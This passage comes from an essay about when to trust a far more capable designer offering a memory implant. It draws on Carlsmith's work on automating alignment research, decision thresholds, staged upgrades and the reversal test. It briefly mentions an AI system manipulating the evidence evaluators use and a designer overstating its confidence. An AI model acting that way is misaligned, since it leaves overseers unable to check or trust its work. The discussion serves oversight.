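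The user therefore needs evidence about the designer as well as about its answers. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between judging an output and judging the process that produced it. A reader can judge a physics textbook by working through its claims, or by finding out who wrote it and how others reviewed it. Most judgments combine the two. A detective may believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob seems unlikely to be able to invent such a story. If Bob were superintelligent, he could invent it easily, so the alibi would be much weaker evidence.

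Evidence about the process can also make up for weak checks on the output. Carlsmith describes an employer whose checks would catch an employee's innocent mistakes but not bugs the employee had hidden. Those checks are enough if the employer also has good reason to think the employee hasn't hidden any.

Researchers can get such evidence about an AI system by studying how its behavior carries over from easier tasks to harder ones. For example, they can train a system on easy physics problems, test it on harder ones that they can still check, and use the result to estimate how it will do on problems they cannot check. Carlsmith says this does not work on a system that manipulates the evidence. It works better if the system cannot tell which answers people can check. The memory implant's evaluators could ask the designer to predict the five-year side effects of older implants whose trials have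 finished but whose results are unpublished. These questions would look to the designer much like questions about the distant future.

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some fields they can watch a number go up, and in ordinary science they can run experiments or check the mathematics. In what he calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy and forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue, and he considers humanity's record there much weaker. The word test gives people a number to watch, and they can study most side effects by experiment. Whether the user's values have survived is partly a conceptual question, because somebody has to decide which changes count.

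He proposes automating the checkable research first and using it to improve the evaluation of everything else. For example, AI systems could run large numbers of experiments on which forms of debate lead an ignorant judge to the right answer, or on how to read an AI system's aims from its internal activity. For the implant, they could first develop better ways to detect a change in someone's values and test them on patients whose families had already noticed one, so that researchers could verify the methods before using them on the implant's users.

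This seems the most promising way to extend a track record, but it has limits. Carlsmith is mainly concerned with AI systems about as good as the best human researchers, and he is only cautiously optimistic even about those. The work of a far more capable designer is much harder to judge. Researchers would also still have to argue about whether a method that works on patients with obvious changes works on patients with subtle ones.

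### How sure the user needs to be

How much confidence is enough depends on what the user stands to gain and lose. Let p be the probability that all four of the designer's claims are true, B the benefit if they are, and L the loss if they are not. Refusing leaves things as they are, so accepting is better on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × L

Adding p × L to both sides gives p × (B + L) > L, and therefore

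p > L / (B + L)

If the possible loss is as large as the possible benefit, the user needs to be more than 50% sure that the upgrade will help before accepting it. If the loss is 99 times as large, they need to be more than 99% sure. A healthy person considering a deep change to their mind is probably closer to the second case.

Being able to reverse the upgrade can greatly lower this threshold because it reduces the loss L. In the table, the loss is assumed to be 99B without reversal and B after a successful reversal, which still leaves the harm of the surgery and the wasted months.

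| Offer | Benefit | Average loss if a claim is false | Required probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight items, no reversal | B | 99B | 99% |
| Eight items, reversal works in 90% of bad cases | B | 10.8B | 92% |
| Eight items, reversal works in 99% of bad cases | B | 1.98B | 66% |
| Six items, half the benefit and a tenth of the loss | 0.5B | 9.9B | 95% |

A smaller change lowers the required probability only if it reduces the loss by a larger proportion than the benefit. If a six-item setting halved both, the required probability would still be 99%.

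Because p is the probability that all four claims are true, it is lower than the user's confidence in any one of them. If the claims are independent and the user is 97% confident in each, p is about 89%. That is more than enough to justify deferring when the loss equals the benefit, but far too low when the loss is 99 times the benefit.

High stakes also make a designer's overconfidence dangerous. A designer might report 99.5% confidence in offers that turn out well only 95% of the time. When L equals B, this error is harmless because the user should accept at either figure. When L is 99B, a user who believes the report will accept and lose about 4B on average. A record of good advice on small decisions might never reveal the problem. By the rule of three, the designer would need about 300 correct predictions in a row, on similar questions, to show that it is wrong less than 1% of the time.

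The user should settle on B and L before the upgrade, because it could change the standards they use to choose them. Some people may consider losing their affection for their children so terrible that no achievable probability would be enough. They can refuse without misjudging the designer.

### Upgrades that improve the checker

The user could go to five items, then six, then seven, instead of straight to eight. If each upgrade were small enough to check and made the user better at checking, they might eventually be able to judge designs that had once been far beyond them. Carlsmith mentions that enhancing people is also attractive because they may keep humanlike values by default, whereas developers have to work out how to give such values to an AI system.

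Whether small steps are safer depends largely on what happens to the checker. In the example below, a single jump has a 12% chance of a serious flaw, and each of four smaller steps has a 3% chance.

| Plan | Share of flaws the user catches | Chance that at least one flaw gets through |
|---|---|---|
| One jump | 50% | 6.0% |
| Four steps, checking stays the same | 50% each time | 5.9% |
| Four steps, checking improves | 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% | 4.1% |
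| Four steps, checking gets worse | 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% | 7.6% |

Dividing the change into steps barely affects these odds by itself, but it lets the user stop early, and a flaw in a small change may do less damage.

The condition for deferring to an expert can also be used to test each step. According to Dorst and colleagues, people should defer to a rational, better-informed future self. Before going from five items to six, the user can ask whether they would rather have their six-item self than their current self judge the next design. If not, they have no reason to think the step would make them a better checker. Dorst and colleagues also show that when a person's change of opinion fails their condition, someone could offer that person two bets, one before the change and one after, that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss.

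There are good reasons to doubt that the checker would improve. A person can hold more items in mind without having good judgment, and the stimulants in the knapsack experiment made people work harder and less systematically. An early upgrade that slightly damaged the user's judgment would also make every later flaw easier to miss. Some harms may appear at eight items without any sign at six. The designer may stay far ahead anyway, since someone who can hold eight items still can't follow an argument with 40,000 steps. Small changes to a person's values can also add up, even when each seems acceptable.

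The user can guard against some of this by having evaluators test them at every step with new designs, some containing planted flaws. The evaluators would stop the upgrades if the share of flaws the user caught fell. People without the implant should also examine each new setting, as long as they can still follow enough of it to be useful. If the user catches a larger share of the planted flaws at each step, that is some evidence that the plan is working.

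### The case against always refusing

Refusing every upgrade that cannot be verified can also be a mistake, and people may prefer to refuse only because it keeps things as they are.

In 2006 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test as a way to detect this bias. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity and also bad to reduce it, they should explain why the present amount is the best one. Someone who doesn't want a memory for eight items presumably doesn't want one for three either, and it would be a striking coincidence if four were ideal.

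Bostrom and Ord also describe a double reversal test. In their example, a chemical in the water supply is going to make people less intelligent, and scientists offer a treatment that permanently raises intelligence by enough to cancel the effect. Most people would accept it. Years later the chemical disappears, leaving everyone more intelligent than they were originally. If people would not then want a second treatment to undo the gain, their original objection to greater intelligence was probably a preference for the status quo.

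The test has legitimate answers. The limit of four may serve some purpose that evolution favored, and changing it may involve risks and other drawbacks even if eight would be better. The memory implant's user can also answer that the test concerns the ability, not the means of getting it. They can agree that eight items would be better than four and still doubt that this device provides them safely. The test is a good reply to someone who says that four is natural and therefore right. It gives a reason to think B is greater than zero, but hardly any information about p or L.

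Waiting also gives up some of the benefit of a sound implant. Suppose a sound implant would provide one point of benefit a year for 40 years, a flawed one would do 360 points of harm whenever the user got it, and the user is 92% sure that this one is sound. Accepting now is worth 0.92 × 40 − 0.08 × 360, or 8 points on average. Waiting five years reduces the possible benefit to 35 points. If other people's experience has a 75% chance of revealing any flaw in that time, waiting is worth 0.92 × 35 − 0.08 × 0.25 × 360, or 25 points. If no flaw could be discovered in those years, waiting would be worth only 3.4 points, and the user should accept now or not at all.

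With these numbers, waiting is better if it has more than about a 16% chance of revealing a flaw. Most healthy users should therefore let others go first. The case for waiting is weaker for someone in the early stages of dementia. They have less time to benefit, they may soon be unable to make the decision, and they are already losing the memory that a bad implant might damage.
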